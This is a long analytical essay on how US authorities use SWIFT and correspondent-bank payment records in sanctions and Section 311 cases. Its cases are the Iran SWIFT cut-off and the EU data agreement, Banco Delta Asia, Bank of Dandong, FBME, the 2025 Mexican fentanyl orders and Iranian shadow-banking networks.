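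The purpose limit is a reason to doubt the link. The main complaint against Iran was its nuclear programme, and the rules forbade counter-proliferation searches, such as one to find out which banks were paying for centrifuge parts. The rules don't prove that no such search took place. They also left a gap, because Iran funded Hezbollah and Hamas. An analyst tracing a Hezbollah financier could lawfully have come across payments through an Iranian bank, and OFAC could have used that information in a terrorism case against the bank, though using it to build a nuclear case would have broken the rules.

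Officials also hardly needed payment records to identify Iran's central bank and large commercial banks. The measure was broad by design, since cutting off a bank affects all its customers, including importers with no connection to the nuclear programme. An EU official said at the time that it could "seriously cripple the banking sector in Iran". The ban evidently hurt Iran, because its foreign minister made lifting it a priority in the nuclear talks, which the eventual agreement did. Governments can do this sort of damage without knowing much about individual payments.

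In an October 2012 interview, Campos's successor Gottfried Leibbrandt compared SWIFT to the internet and said, "we connect everybody and we do not listen in on the conversation" (quoted in Heath 2024, *Neutrality and Governance in a Weaponized World*). SWIFT had disconnected a large part of Iran's banking system seven months earlier and had been supplying records to the Treasury for about eleven years. He may have meant that SWIFT did not choose to disconnect the banks or supply the records.

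### How European law kept the two uses apart

SWIFT is based in Belgium and subject to EU law, and in 2012 an EU measure required it to disconnect Iranian banks. The US Treasury used American subpoenas to get SWIFT's records from its centre in Virginia. So at first the power to search SWIFT's records and the power to disconnect banks came from different laws, and the Treasury could read European customers' messages without asking any European government.

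After the 2006 disclosure, Europeans questioned whether the Treasury's access to SWIFT data was consistent with the EU's 1995 data protection directive, as the Federal Register's *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007) records. The Treasury replied in June 2007 with written commitments about how it would handle the data. The EU acknowledged that the Treasury had the authority to subpoena the data. SWIFT changed its contracts to tell customers more and joined Safe Harbor, a scheme under which American organisations promised to protect European personal data.

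The company's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that since the beginning of 2010 SWIFT has processed and archived messages sent within Europe only at its European centres. The US Treasury could no longer obtain these messages by subpoenaing SWIFT's centre in Virginia, so it needed an agreement with the EU. The two sides reached an interim agreement in November 2009, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010.

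That spring David Cohen, the Treasury's assistant secretary for terrorist financing, warned in *Remarks to the Washington Institute for Near East Policy* that each day without the data brought a real risk of missing something crucial. He named no investigation that had been harmed. Parliament accepted a revised agreement in July, and it took effect on 1 August, after European privacy law had kept part of the data from the United States for seven months.

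Under the agreement, Europol checks that each American request for data stored in Europe is narrow and necessary. Requests may not cover payments made through the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for euro transfers within Europe. Cohen said that the Treasury had limited its searches to terrorism from the start, before the agreement required it. The agreement turned that American promise into an international obligation, with overseers who could block a search, which made the limit much harder for a later administration to drop.

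Cohen's speech shows that little besides rules separated the search for terrorist money from the work on Iran sanctions. He opened by saying that his office was helping to prepare tough new sanctions on Iran, then described the SWIFT data as "purely and exclusively a counter-terrorism tool". The Treasury keeps the data on a separate computer network, but the same office worked on both.

Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues that law helped turn SWIFT into an instrument of surveillance. The essay names four legal processes that create the conditions for using a network this way: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. The 2010 dispute fits the last of these well. The agreement that gave the Treasury a legal route to European data also barred it from using the data for most sanctions work.

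Europe had less success in keeping control over who was disconnected from SWIFT. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, it threatened to reimpose restrictions on Iran's use of SWIFT, and the EU resisted. SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions anyway, saying this was for the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman describe the decision as a response to the threat of American sanctions. That is hard to reconcile with their view that the United States would have had trouble acting alone in 2012. Germany's foreign minister responded by calling for European payment channels less exposed to American pressure.

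The difference probably arose because a subpoena depends on where the records are, so SWIFT could put European messages out of reach by moving them. Moving servers could not protect the company from a threat of sanctions, because it relied on American banks as members and users. Farrell and Newman's account of 2018 gives no sign that SWIFT's records influenced the choice of banks that time either.

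### Is the programme worth its cost in privacy?

Supporters of the programme can point to serious cases. During the investigation of the 2006 plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, the Treasury passed search results to European governments. Those governments foiled the plot and later convicted three men. After a gunman attacked Vienna in 2020, the Treasury gave Austrian police and Europol 237 leads. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge who examined the programme for the EU, reported in 2008 and 2010 that the programme had considerable value, particularly for Europe. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, agreed in 2020 that the programme was valuable and said it protected privacy appropriately, though the board's staff recommended better training and written guidance.

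A payment record can also show things that an informant can't, such as an account number, an address or the branch someone used. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019) says the data often fills in missing links in an investigation. That is plausible, but the Treasury chose most of the published examples, and none shows what investigators would have found without the SWIFT data. European governments could help show this, but the Treasury told the reviewers that those governments seldom say whether its leads were useful.

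The privacy objection applies even before the Treasury searches the data, because SWIFT sends it messages about people whom nobody suspects of anything, and it can keep them for five years. The Treasury won't publish how many messages it receives, arguing that terrorists could learn from detailed figures which regions and message types to avoid. Many of the safeguards also operate in secret. The European reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury checked their report for classified material before publication.

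Individuals can ask whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but the agreement gives them no right to learn whether the Treasury holds their data. In the three years covered by the sixth review, the Treasury received no requests from European data protection authorities to check whether rights had been respected. People who cannot know that an analyst looked at their payments have little reason to ask, though the lack of requests might also mean that few people mind.

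The reviewers were satisfied overall but complained about deletion. Analysts open most messages for a few seconds, see nothing of interest and close them. Opening a message makes it "extracted data", which the five-year deletion deadline does not cover, so the Treasury could keep an innocent customer's payment message for longer if an analyst had opened it. The European Commission reported no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete such data. The Treasury was working on software to return messages of no interest to the main database, where the deadline would apply again.

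## Banks cut off one at a time: Banco Delta Asia, Bank of Dandong and three Mexican firms

In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks as a group. Under Section 311 the US Treasury can target a single foreign bank, and it has to publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices. If payment records shape Treasury's choice of target, these notices are a good place to look for evidence of this.

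FinCEN usually begins by publishing a finding that the bank is a primary money laundering concern, along with a proposed rule that would bar it from correspondent accounts in the United States. After taking comments, it may issue a final rule. Until that rule takes effect, American banks have no legal duty to close the target's account. FinCEN has used the power mainly against banks, though in 2025 it also named Huione, a Cambodian financial group that handled cryptocurrency.

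### Banco Delta Asia: a run before the ban

On 15 September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, the fourth smallest commercial bank in Macau, with about 340 employees and eight branches, one of them in a casino. FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005) accused the bank of serving North Korean government agencies and front companies for more than twenty years. North Korea allegedly paid the bank a fee for access with little oversight. Senior bank officials allegedly accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars, and agreed to put the notes into circulation. The head of one front company was charged with trying to deposit counterfeit money at the bank and had to leave Macau, but the bank kept the company as a customer.

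FinCEN attributed its case to "a variety of sources". It cited newspapers and congressional research on North Korean crime in general, but for most of its specific claims about the bank, it cited nothing an outsider could check. It did not mention records from American correspondent banks. Such records may have played some part, because FinCEN accused the bank of making several multi-million-dollar wire transfers for a front company, and any that were in dollars probably passed through New York. But most of the accusations concerned cash, and a New York bank's records would not show who handed over banknotes in Macau or what the manager promised to do with them. An informant or a police investigation is a more likely source for those claims.

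FinCEN conceded that it was difficult to determine how much of the bank's business was legitimate, but concluded that illegitimate use significantly outweighed legitimate use.

One day after the announcement, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority alerted every bank it supervised and advised them to consider "appropriate actions" (HKMA circular, *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act*, 2005). Customers quickly withdrew about $130 million, roughly a third of Banco Delta Asia's $390 million in deposits. Macau's government supplied the bank with cash and put a three-person committee in charge of it. Many of the bank's correspondents in North America, Europe and Asia closed its accounts.

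These details come from the final rule, FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, dates the rule to 14 March 2007, eighteen months after the finding. By then FinCEN knew of no American bank that still held an account for Banco Delta Asia, so the ban mostly prohibited something that had already stopped.

Correspondent banks left before they had to because a small bank in Macau brought them very little income, and continuing to serve it risked trouble with the American authorities. The Treasury wanted this reaction. When it named the bank, Under Secretary Stuart Levey said the action would warn "the global community" about it (U.S. Treasury).

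### The best evidence came later

The final rule gave much more detail than the finding. FinCEN reported that in 2002 a single North Korean-linked customer had deposited more than $50 million in cash at Banco Delta Asia, over half of the bank's bulk cash deposits that year. Two related companies had been moving money for North Korean banks, and Banco Delta Asia knew this but agreed to keep treating them as ordinary businesses. It had offered one large cash depositor a discount to keep its business, and kept accepting its money after learning that another institution had refused it. When employees questioned a suspicious customer, senior managers sometimes just vouched for the customer verbally.

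FinCEN said in a footnote that some of this information came from classified sources, but most came from an accounting firm's review of the North Korean accounts and from the US government's own reading of the bank's documents. The bank's new management had brought in two accounting firms after the finding to investigate the accusations and repair the bank's controls. Naming the bank led to the US government's access to these records, so they cannot explain why FinCEN chose the bank in 2005. This gives some support to former Treasury official Patrick O'Brien's claim that cutting someone off can produce information, although he expected to get it by watching where money moved next.

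The review did not settle the dispute. The accountants warned that their findings were not a reliable audit, because they doubted that the bank had given them complete and accurate records. FinCEN said it knew of several North Korean accounts that the bank had not shown the accountants.

The bank argued that it had closed all its North Korean accounts and was rewriting its controls. FinCEN replied that this did not cure its "historical proclivity" to seek out such customers, and that the old owner might run it again. The bank's lawyers, Jones Day, later answered in a petition that the chairman and majority shareholder, a Mr Au, had no intention of bringing back the managers replaced in October 2005. The bank also presented Macau's rescue as a sign of official confidence, but FinCEN thought it might show a lack of confidence in the bank's ability to fix itself. Given this reasoning, it is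 hard to see how the bank could have got the finding lifted without changing its owner.

FinCEN lifted the measure against Banco Delta Asia in August 2020. NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering* reports that this followed more than a decade of appeals and the settlement of a 2013 lawsuit. In its *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL*, FinCEN said it would reassess whether the bank was currently a concern, but it did not clear the bank.

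### Getting $25 million back to North Korea

After the finding, Macau's government froze roughly $25 million in accounts that it linked to North Korea. It did so on its own authority; Section 311 does not freeze money.

The $25 million was a tiny sum for a state, but it held up negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea stayed away from the six-country talks for over a year, demanding an end to the financial pressure, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its main reactor. In March, within days of issuing the final rule, the Treasury accepted that North Korea could have all the money.

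The money was still not transferred, because banks were reluctant to handle funds that the Treasury had spent eighteen months describing as dirty. They had been told that they could handle the funds, but they were not obliged to. In June 2007 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the money to Russia's central bank, which passed it to a Russian commercial bank where North Korea had an account. North Korea shut the reactor in July.

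People who favour this kind of pressure can point out that it got North Korea's attention when many other measures hadn't, and gave American negotiators something to trade. Critics can say that it held up talks for more than a year, during which North Korea tested a bomb. Both are probably right. A cut-off can also be hard to reverse. After a single Treasury announcement frightened banks away, it took months of diplomacy and the help of two central banks to get one payment through.

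### Bank of Dandong: what 17 per cent means

Bank of Dandong was a small Chinese bank near the North Korean border, 148th in size out of 196. On 29 June 2017 FinCEN proposed to bar it, and it issued the final rule on 8 November. FinCEN was still renewing the rule's paperwork in January 2024 (FinCEN, 2024). China objected, as it usually does when American sanctions go beyond those of the United Nations.

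This time FinCEN said which records it had used. Its *Proposal of Special Measure against Bank of Dandong* (2017) relied on transaction data for May 2012 to May 2015 that American financial institutions had supplied under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires them to keep records and report to the government. FinCEN estimated from these data and "other information" that at least 17 per cent of the bank's customer transactions through its American correspondent accounts involved companies that had done business with, or on behalf of, North Korean entities under American and UN sanctions.

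FinCEN's wording means the 17 per cent could include payments in which no North Korean took part. Suppose a Chinese coal importer once paid a sanctioned North Korean bank, and later bought machinery from Germany in dollars through Bank of Dandong. The machinery payment could count towards the 17 per cent because of the importer's earlier dealings with the North Korean bank. The think tank FDD (2017) overlooked this distinction when it wrote that 17 per cent of Bank of Dandong's transactions were linked to sanctioned North Korean companies.

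The figure also covers customer transactions only. Of the $2.5 billion or more that went through the American accounts, FinCEN classed at least $786 million as payments for businesses and individuals. The rest were transfers between banks. FinCEN did not specify whether it had measured the 17 per cent by value or by number of payments. If by value, the suspect companies' payments came to

$$0.17 \times \$786\text{ million} \approx \$134\text{ million},$$

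or about 5 per cent of all the dollars that passed through.

One company, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, may account for around two-fifths of the $134 million. FinCEN traced $56 million that Bank of Dandong moved through American banks for the company between October 2012 and December 2014. The company owned part of the bank until December 2016, and the United States had sanctioned it that year for acting on behalf of Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank.

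FinCEN argued that the bank probably handled more North Korean business than the agency could identify, because North Korea hides behind companies that other people register. American banks had also flagged a substantial amount of suspicious activity, such as payments with no obvious commercial purpose between apparent shell companies.

This is the clearest official evidence so far in these cases that hub records were used in a decision to cut off a named bank. FinCEN gave the source of the data, the period it covered and the amounts, whereas the Treasury had claimed only that SWIFT records "directly informed" some listings.

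It is less clear that the records led FinCEN to the bank. FinCEN did not credit its most serious accusations to American banks. It reported that Korea Kwangson had a representative working inside Bank of Dandong in May 2012, and that in early 2016 customers used accounts there to move millions of dollars for companies buying ballistic missile technology. The 2016 transactions came after the three years of American data had ended. The published reasons are consistent with investigators first noticing the bank in suspicious activity reports. They are equally consistent with investigators starting from Dandong Hongxiang, or from a source who knew about the Korea Kwangson representative, and then using the correspondent data to measure how much business the bank did in dollars.

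### What FBME could find out and contest

FBME Bank, which had its head office in Tanzania but did most of its business in Cyprus, tested how much of the evidence a bank can get when FinCEN accuses it on the basis of payment data.

FinCEN named FBME in July 2014. It counted at least 4,500 suspicious wire transfers by FBME's customers through American correspondent accounts over about six years, worth at least $875 million. After FinCEN issued a final rule in 2015, the bank sued in the federal district court in Washington. In August, a day before the ban would have begun, Judge Christopher Cooper blocked it. He thought the bank would probably succeed in arguing that FinCEN had not disclosed the unclassified evidence it was free to share and had not properly considered a milder measure than a complete ban.

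FinCEN then released some material, took new comments and issued a second rule in March 2016. FBME criticized how FinCEN had used totals from suspicious activity reports, and that September the judge sent the rule back again because FinCEN hadn't properly answered the criticism. FinCEN gave a fuller explanation, and the judge upheld the ban in April 2017.

So a target can force FinCEN to share part of the file, answer objections to its statistics and explain why it rejected a lighter measure. But the target can't check the underlying reports, which are confidential by law. FinCEN also noted in the Banco Delta Asia finding that the Treasury may show classified evidence to a judge without letting the bank's lawyers see it. Ayman Joumaa had a similar problem when he contested his listing by OFAC.

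The secrecy matters because a bank often files a suspicious activity report without knowing the customer's explanation. Someone who could see the 4,500 transfers might be able to match some to invoices and explain them, but FBME could only argue about the total. A judge can read the secret evidence, but he doesn't know the customers, and nobody present has an interest in showing that a given payment was innocent.

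Delay hurts the target as well. FBME won the early rounds in court, but Cyprus revoked its branch's licence in December 2015, while the case was still going on, and Tanzania closed the bank in May 2017.

### The fentanyl orders against CIBanco, Intercam and Vector

On 25 June 2025, FinCEN named two Mexican banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector, as primary money laundering concerns in connection with opioid trafficking. U.S. Treasury's *Takes First Actions Under FEND Off Fentanyl Act* describes the orders as FinCEN's first under two laws on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. CIBanco had more than 200 branches and Intercam more than 70, making both much bigger targets than Banco Delta Asia.

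The FEND Off Fentanyl Act of 2024 gave FinCEN a new measure alongside the five in Section 311. Under Section 311, FinCEN can close correspondent accounts only by issuing a regulation, so it had to publish a proposal on Banco Delta Asia and take comments. The new measure lets it prohibit "certain transmittals of funds" by order, so a firm can learn of the accusation and the ban on the same day. In *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting Certain Transmittals of Funds Involving CIBanco S.A*, FinCEN noted that the law did not require it to weigh any particular factor, such as how much legitimate business a firm does, though it used Section 311's factors as a guide.

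The standard of proof is the same, "reasonable grounds", but the accusation has to involve opioids, which is hard to prove from payments. FinCEN wrote that in the first half of 2023 a CIBanco employee knowingly helped create an account "to purportedly launder" $10 million for a member of the Gulf Cartel, a Mexican drug organisation. It assessed that the account "likely" helped the cartel's opioid trafficking. FinCEN described the account's purpose but did not say how much money went through it.

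The other main accusation was that the firms paid for precursor chemicals, the ingredients of fentanyl, which Mexican traffickers buy mostly from China. Whistleblowers Blog's *FinCEN Orders Against Three Mexican Banks Under New FEND Off Fentanyl Act* summarises the claim against CIBanco. The Treasury put the payments to Chinese suppliers at more than $2.1 million for CIBanco and more than $1.5 million for Intercam between 2021 and 2024, and more than $1 million for Vector between 2018 and 2023. The trade publication MoneyLaundering.com, in *FinCEN Uses Powerful Measure Against Banks, Brokerage in Mexico* (2025), said the accusations involved tens of millions of dollars in all.

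These transfers may well have left records at a hub. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting Certain Transmittals of Funds Involving Intercam Banco* states that Intercam's transfers for chemicals were in dollars and that the bank had accounts with at least two American institutions. But it attributes the finding to "non-public information", which could mean correspondent records, an informant, an intercepted message or a mixture. FinCEN did name the data it used in the Bank of Dandong case. The Mexican orders are therefore weaker evidence than that case that hub records guided the choice of target, even if such records mattered more in the Mexican cases.

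Mexico's government replied that it had seen no proof. Its finance ministry had asked the Treasury for evidence and said it received only details of transfers to legally registered Chinese companies, of a kind common in ordinary trade. President Claudia Sheinbaum said Mexico would act if there was evidence, but that she could not accept the accusation without it.

Both governments could have been reporting honestly. The Treasury may have had an informant whom it would not expose even to Mexico. Mexico's complaint is also reasonable, because many chemicals that traffickers use have lawful uses too, and a payment record shows the buyer, the seller and the amount, but not what the buyer did with the chemicals. British officials had the same difficulty with Lavino's ore in 1916.

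Despite the uncertainty, Mexico's banking regulator put temporary managers in charge of the three firms within days. FinCEN had meant the bans to begin 21 days after publication. In July FinCEN (2025) postponed them by 45 days, to 4 September, and in a further order FinCEN (2025) moved the date to 20 October. The bans therefore took almost four months to begin, nearly as long as the rule against Bank of Dandong, even though the Treasury could skip the comment stage.

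In the meantime, Kapital, a Mexican banking group, agreed to take over Intercam's business, and another brokerage, Finamex, agreed to take over Vector's clients. CIBanco lost its licence in October 2025 and went into liquidation. The ban then hindered the liquidation, and in April 2026 FinCEN had to amend the order so that Mexico's government could make the necessary payments.

### Harm to the other customers

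The targeting may have been precise in its choice of banks. Banco Delta Asia and Bank of Dandong both seem to have had serious North Korean business, and FinCEN may have been right about the Mexican firms too. But the targeting looks much less precise when judged by the customers it affected.

The $25 million that Macau froze was about 6 per cent of Banco Delta Asia's deposits before the finding. That understates the North Korean share of its business, since balances are a snapshot and FinCEN suspected that front companies had moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash through the bank over the years. Even so, most of the money in the accounts seems to have belonged to other customers. At Bank of Dandong, FinCEN tied at least 17 per cent of customer transactions to companies that had dealt with sanctioned North Koreans, which left as much as 83 per cent with no stated tie. It described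 much of the customer business as letters of credit, invoice payments and transfers between individuals, which "could be indicative of legitimate business activity". Some of those customers may have been undetected fronts, but it's hard to believe that nearly all of them were.

FinCEN knew about this harm and accepted it, reasoning that Macau had plenty of other banks and that the danger from North Korea's weapons outweighed any legitimate business at Bank of Dandong. It also had a decent argument against gentler measures. Extra record-keeping does little if the bank helps its customers hide who they are, and a list of banned front companies works only until they register new names.

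A more selective option was to let the bank drop its suspect customers and then check that it had done so, as Britain did with the Irving Bank in 1915. Banco Delta Asia offered something close to this when it closed its North Korean accounts. FinCEN didn't trust the bank, partly because it had concealed accounts from its own accountants. Most of the correspondent records that might have helped to check a promise were also gone, because the bank had lost its American account. It could still reach the dollar system indirectly through other foreign banks' accounts, but those transactions are harder to monitor.

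Other banks make the harm broader than the law requires. A correspondent bank in New York or Frankfurt has no file on the named bank's customers, so it can't easily separate the honest importers from the rest, and it closes the named bank's account. FinCEN recorded in 2007 that Banco Delta Asia had lost correspondents in Europe and Asia. In 2017 it still argued that Bank of Dandong could carry on legitimate business through its accounts in euros, yen, sterling, and Hong Kong and Australian dollars. Bethencourt and Pasquali, in *In Unprecedented Move, FinCEN Blacklists Chinese Bank Tied to North Korea*, wrote that Section 311 had turned earlier targets into "banking pariahs" and forced some into receivership.

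Better records can help FinCEN choose the right bank, and might even identify every guilty customer, but innocent customers still lose their bank when FinCEN cuts off the whole institution. Sparing them also takes a narrower order. The 2024 law allows this, because FinCEN can name a class of transactions or a type of account instead of an institution. FinCEN used the power against whole firms, although it exempted Intercam's American subsidiaries. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Mexican Banks Targeted by FinCEN* (2025) points out that the orders froze no assets and bound only the financial institutions that FinCEN regulates. But those institutions had to prepare to stop "any and all" transfers involving the three firms, including the wages and school fees of people who had no part in the chemical purchases.

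## Iran's front companies in the records of American correspondent banks

The Treasury sanctions Iran's front companies individually, dozens at a time, even though their owners can register new ones. Sanctioning the companies rather than their banks spares the banks' other customers, but officials first have to work out which of the many trading companies in Dubai and Hong Kong are moving money for Iran. Payment records should be unusually useful for identifying them.

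FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking*, published in October 2025, describes bank records of about $9 billion in 2024 payments that passed through correspondent accounts in the United States and may have been linked to Iran. FinCEN uses "shadow banking" to mean the network of front companies, banks and money exchangers that helps Iran get around sanctions.

### How FinCEN chose the payments

FinCEN began with payments that a bank, or FinCEN itself, had connected to Iranian shadow banking. Some came from suspicious activity reports that banks filed between February 2024 and July 2025. Others came from reports by American institutions on correspondent transactions from "specified foreign financial agencies". FinCEN doesn't name these agencies or say how many payments came from each source. The split matters because officials who ask about a particular foreign institution presumably suspect it already.

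FinCEN then dropped payments under $500,000, a threshold it based on earlier research into these networks. It also removed payments whose link to Iran it could not corroborate with bank reports or open sources. That left 2,027 payments, averaging about $4.4 million.

The $9 billion leaves out much of Iran's trade. Banks can only report what they notice, and many payments never reach an American bank. The US Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Shadow Banking Networks Moving Billions in Foreign Currency*, a press release on a later round of sanctions, explains that Iran settles its oil sales mainly in Chinese yuan and relies on exchange houses to convert the proceeds. It estimates that shadow banking handles tens of billions of dollars in trade a year.

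The total may be too high for the trade it does cover. FinCEN warns that bank reports can mix legal payments with illegal ones and can include transfers that were never completed. The total can also count the same money several times. Suppose a buyer pays $10 million for a cargo of oil, the seller passes the money to a shell company in Hong Kong, and that company sends it to another in Dubai. If all three transfers go through New York and end up in the dataset, one $10 million cargo adds $30 million to the total.

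### From an oil buyer to a shell company in Dubai

FinCEN sorted the companies by what they appeared to do. The amounts for each kind of company add up to more than the $9 billion total because a payment between two different kinds is counted under both.

| Type of company | Sent or received in 2024 | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | about $5 billion | Pass money on and hide who owns it |
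| Oil companies linked to Iran | about $4 billion | Buy and sell sanctioned oil |
| Shipping companies | about $707 million | Carry the oil |
| Investment companies | about $665 million | Give Iran access to foreign markets |
| Procurement companies | about $413 million | Buy technology that Iran cannot import legally |

In a typical chain, an oil buyer in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates pays an Iran-linked oil company in the Emirates or a shell company in Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong shell sends dollars on to a shell in Dubai. Shipping companies got most of their money from the oil companies, and procurement firms got most of theirs from the Hong Kong shells. The shipping companies also sent about $93 million to international law firms' escrow accounts to buy tankers.

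Most of the Hong Kong companies banked outside Hong Kong. The likely shell companies sent about $4.2 billion, 89 per cent of it from accounts in mainland China that Hong Kong companies held as non-residents. A single payment could therefore involve a company registered in Hong Kong, its bank in mainland China, a recipient in Dubai and a correspondent bank in New York that had no file on either company.

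Likely shell companies sent about $3.4 billion, more than a third of the money in the dataset, to other likely shell companies. In the first half of 2024, one company in Dubai received over $400 million from three in Hong Kong.

Exchange houses in Iran arrange many of these payments. VOA, the US government broadcaster, reports that they use front companies abroad to pay and collect money for sanctioned customers at home. An exchange house can then use an Iranian exporter's earnings in Hong Kong to pay an Iranian importer's bill in Dubai without the money entering Iran, and no Iranian name has to appear on the payment order.

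FinCEN therefore had to look for indirect signs. It flagged companies that were newly registered, had little or no internet presence, and made large payments for no clear purpose. It also flagged companies that had similar names to Iranian companies already on OFAC's list, or shared their addresses or counterparties.

### Do 166 companies run the network?

FinCEN found that 166 companies linked to Iran conducted 95 per cent of the activity in the dataset, or about $52 million each on average. The network is probably less concentrated than these figures suggest because of how FinCEN filtered the payments, so a few rounds of OFAC listings would probably disrupt less of it than they appear to. FinCEN left out smaller payments, so a front company that made fifty payments of $400,000 would have moved $20 million without appearing in the dataset. FinCEN also removed payments it could not corroborate,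 which excluded little-known companies, probably including the newest and best-hidden fronts.

Control of the network may still be concentrated in ways the payments don't show. The Treasury's press release lists 13 front companies that supported one exchange house, Opal Exchange. The same few exchange houses might control dozens of the 166 companies, and they can register more when they lose some.

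### The Zarringhalam network and later rounds

On 6 June 2025, four months before FinCEN published its analysis, OFAC listed more than 30 people and companies in the network of three Iranian brothers, Mansour, Nasser and Fazlolah Zarringhalam. CUS's *US Treasury Report* (2025) reprints the Treasury's accusation that the brothers had laundered billions of dollars through exchange houses and front companies. The fronts, which included Magical Eagle and Golden Pen General Trading, held accounts in several currencies at various banks to take payments for Iranian oil and petrochemicals.

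The places and methods in the Zarringhalam case closely match FinCEN's findings. FinCEN's analysis describes the case but attributes the details to OFAC, whereas it attributes the examples from its dataset to bank reporting. It does not confirm that the brothers' companies were among the 166 companies in the dataset.

The US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Additional Elements of Iran’s “Shadow Banking” Network* announced the next round of sanctions, against 22 companies in Hong Kong, the Emirates and Turkey. Many of the accusations concern specific payments in 2024. One Hong Kong company, Queens Ring, allegedly received more than $50 million from other fronts for the Qods Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

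A correspondent bank could have supplied the names, dates and amounts for any of these payments made in dollars. It could not have known that Qods Force officials were behind the transfers, or that a Turkish oil buyer had coordinated its purchases with them and paid partly in cash by courier. The Treasury must have had other sources for those claims, and it doesn't say where the payment details came from.

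In April 2026, the Treasury sanctioned another 35 people and entities, according to dpa-AFX's *US Sanctions Iran Shadow Banking Facilitators*. They included a "rahbar" company, a private firm that runs overseas shell companies for an Iranian bank. On 23 November 2026, OFAC listed more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and people.

### Did the bank reports come before the listings?

FinCEN gives 26 short examples from its dataset. Ten involve a company that OFAC "later designated", and another involves a tanker that OFAC later listed. FinCEN doesn't name the companies, and several of the examples may concern the same one, so there could be as few as five companies. It also doesn't say how many of the 166 OFAC has listed.

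FinCEN calls a company "later designated" if OFAC listed it after the payment, even if the bank reported the payment only after the listing. The term therefore doesn't show that bank reports led OFAC to list these companies. Suppose a Hong Kong company sends $20 million to Dubai in May 2024 and its New York bank notices nothing. OFAC lists the company in June 2025, the bank searches its old records for the name, and in July it reports the payment. The dataset dates the payment to May 2024, so FinCEN can truthfully call the company "later designated", although the listing prompted the report.

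On the day OFAC listed the Zarringhalam network, FinCEN replaced its 2018 guidance to banks with new advice on how to spot Iranian shadow banking (Oaks, 2025, *FinCEN Releases Data Showing $9 Billion In Iranian Shadow Banking Activity*). The dataset includes reports that banks filed until July, so they had several weeks to search old payments for the listed names and the new warning signs.

Flagging companies for their resemblance to listed ones creates a longer loop. If OFAC lists a company, others at the same address look suspicious, and if OFAC lists one of those too, its counterparties become clues. This is a sensible way to find replacements for a front company that has closed, but it can also spread a mistake, particularly when the address belongs to an agent who registers companies for hundreds of unrelated clients. FinCEN says it checked the bank reports for a link to Iran because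 the same signs appear in other kinds of crime. It doesn't say how many companies the check ruled out.

In May 2026 FinCEN (2026) sent banks an alert about the Revolutionary Guards. It told them to watch for Hong Kong companies with non-resident accounts in China that make large payments in round dollar amounts to trading companies in the Emirates. This pattern closely matches the main route in the 2024 data. FinCEN also asked banks to include a code in any resulting report, which makes the reports easy to collect. In its press release on the 2024 analysis, FinCEN said that such publications "enhance feedback loops" between officials and the banks that report to them.

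FinCEN's next analysis, published in November 2026, covered payments from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Minfin's *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026), FinCEN found that Iran's methods had hardly changed and that the Emirates, Hong Kong and Singapore were still the main centres. This may well be true, but FinCEN had spent over a year telling banks to look in those places, so it would probably have received many reports about them even if Iran had moved some of its business elsewhere.

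The breadth of the sanctions campaign could also explain why companies appear both in bank reports and on OFAC's list. In February 2025 President Trump ordered "maximum pressure" on Iran, and OFAC has since listed more than 1,000 people, companies, ships and aircraft. With that many listings, some companies in any large set of suspected Iranian fronts will end up on the list, whatever first drew attention to them.

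Correspondent records probably helped OFAC build at least some of these cases, given how much the Treasury knew about individual payments. The published evidence doesn't show that officials first learned of the companies from those records. FinCEN could largely settle that question without naming anyone by publishing the date of the first bank report on each of the 166 companies, the date of any OFAC listing, and the number of companies never listed.

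### Banque Misr's branches in the Emirates

The link between records and a cut-off is clearer in a case against a bank. On 28 August 2026 FinCEN proposed using Section 311 to bar the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state bank, from American correspondent accounts. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), it did so because it had identified 103 potential Iranian front companies that moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026.

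The proposal applies only to the branches in the Emirates, so it is narrower than the ban on Bank of Dandong. L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all’Iran* reported in November that the comment period had ended on 1 October and that the proposed ban had not yet taken effect.

FinCEN dated about $520 million of the $1.8 billion to the most recent twelve months, or roughly $43 million a month, compared with about $71 million a month in the previous year and a half. The bank may have turned some of these customers away, or the fronts may have moved to other banks. The war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, could also have reduced their business. But some of the decline may not be real, because FinCEN has had less time to identify the newest fronts.

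### What happened to the network after the listings

A sanctioned front company loses access to dollars, but its owners can start another. According to the April 2026 announcement, rahbar companies manage thousands of shell companies overseas. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Shadow Banking Network* describes the June 2024 round, which sanctioned 44 companies and four men. Even the largest rounds against shadow banking have therefore covered a small fraction of the fronts that the Treasury believes exist.

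Owners also disguise their nationality by buying foreign citizenship. Opal Exchange's owner and his partner bought citizenship of Dominica and gave their nationality as Dominican when they registered many of their fronts in their own names. A bank that checked only their nationality would have found no link to Iran.

None of this shows the rebuilding time, the time a network needs to restore its business after a listing. FinCEN used recent registration as a reason to flag companies, so the many new companies in its data aren't good evidence of rapid replacement. A better test would be whether payments fell after the June 2024 listings and how soon they recovered. FinCEN has the dates of all 2,027 payments, but it published only totals for the year and a few examples.

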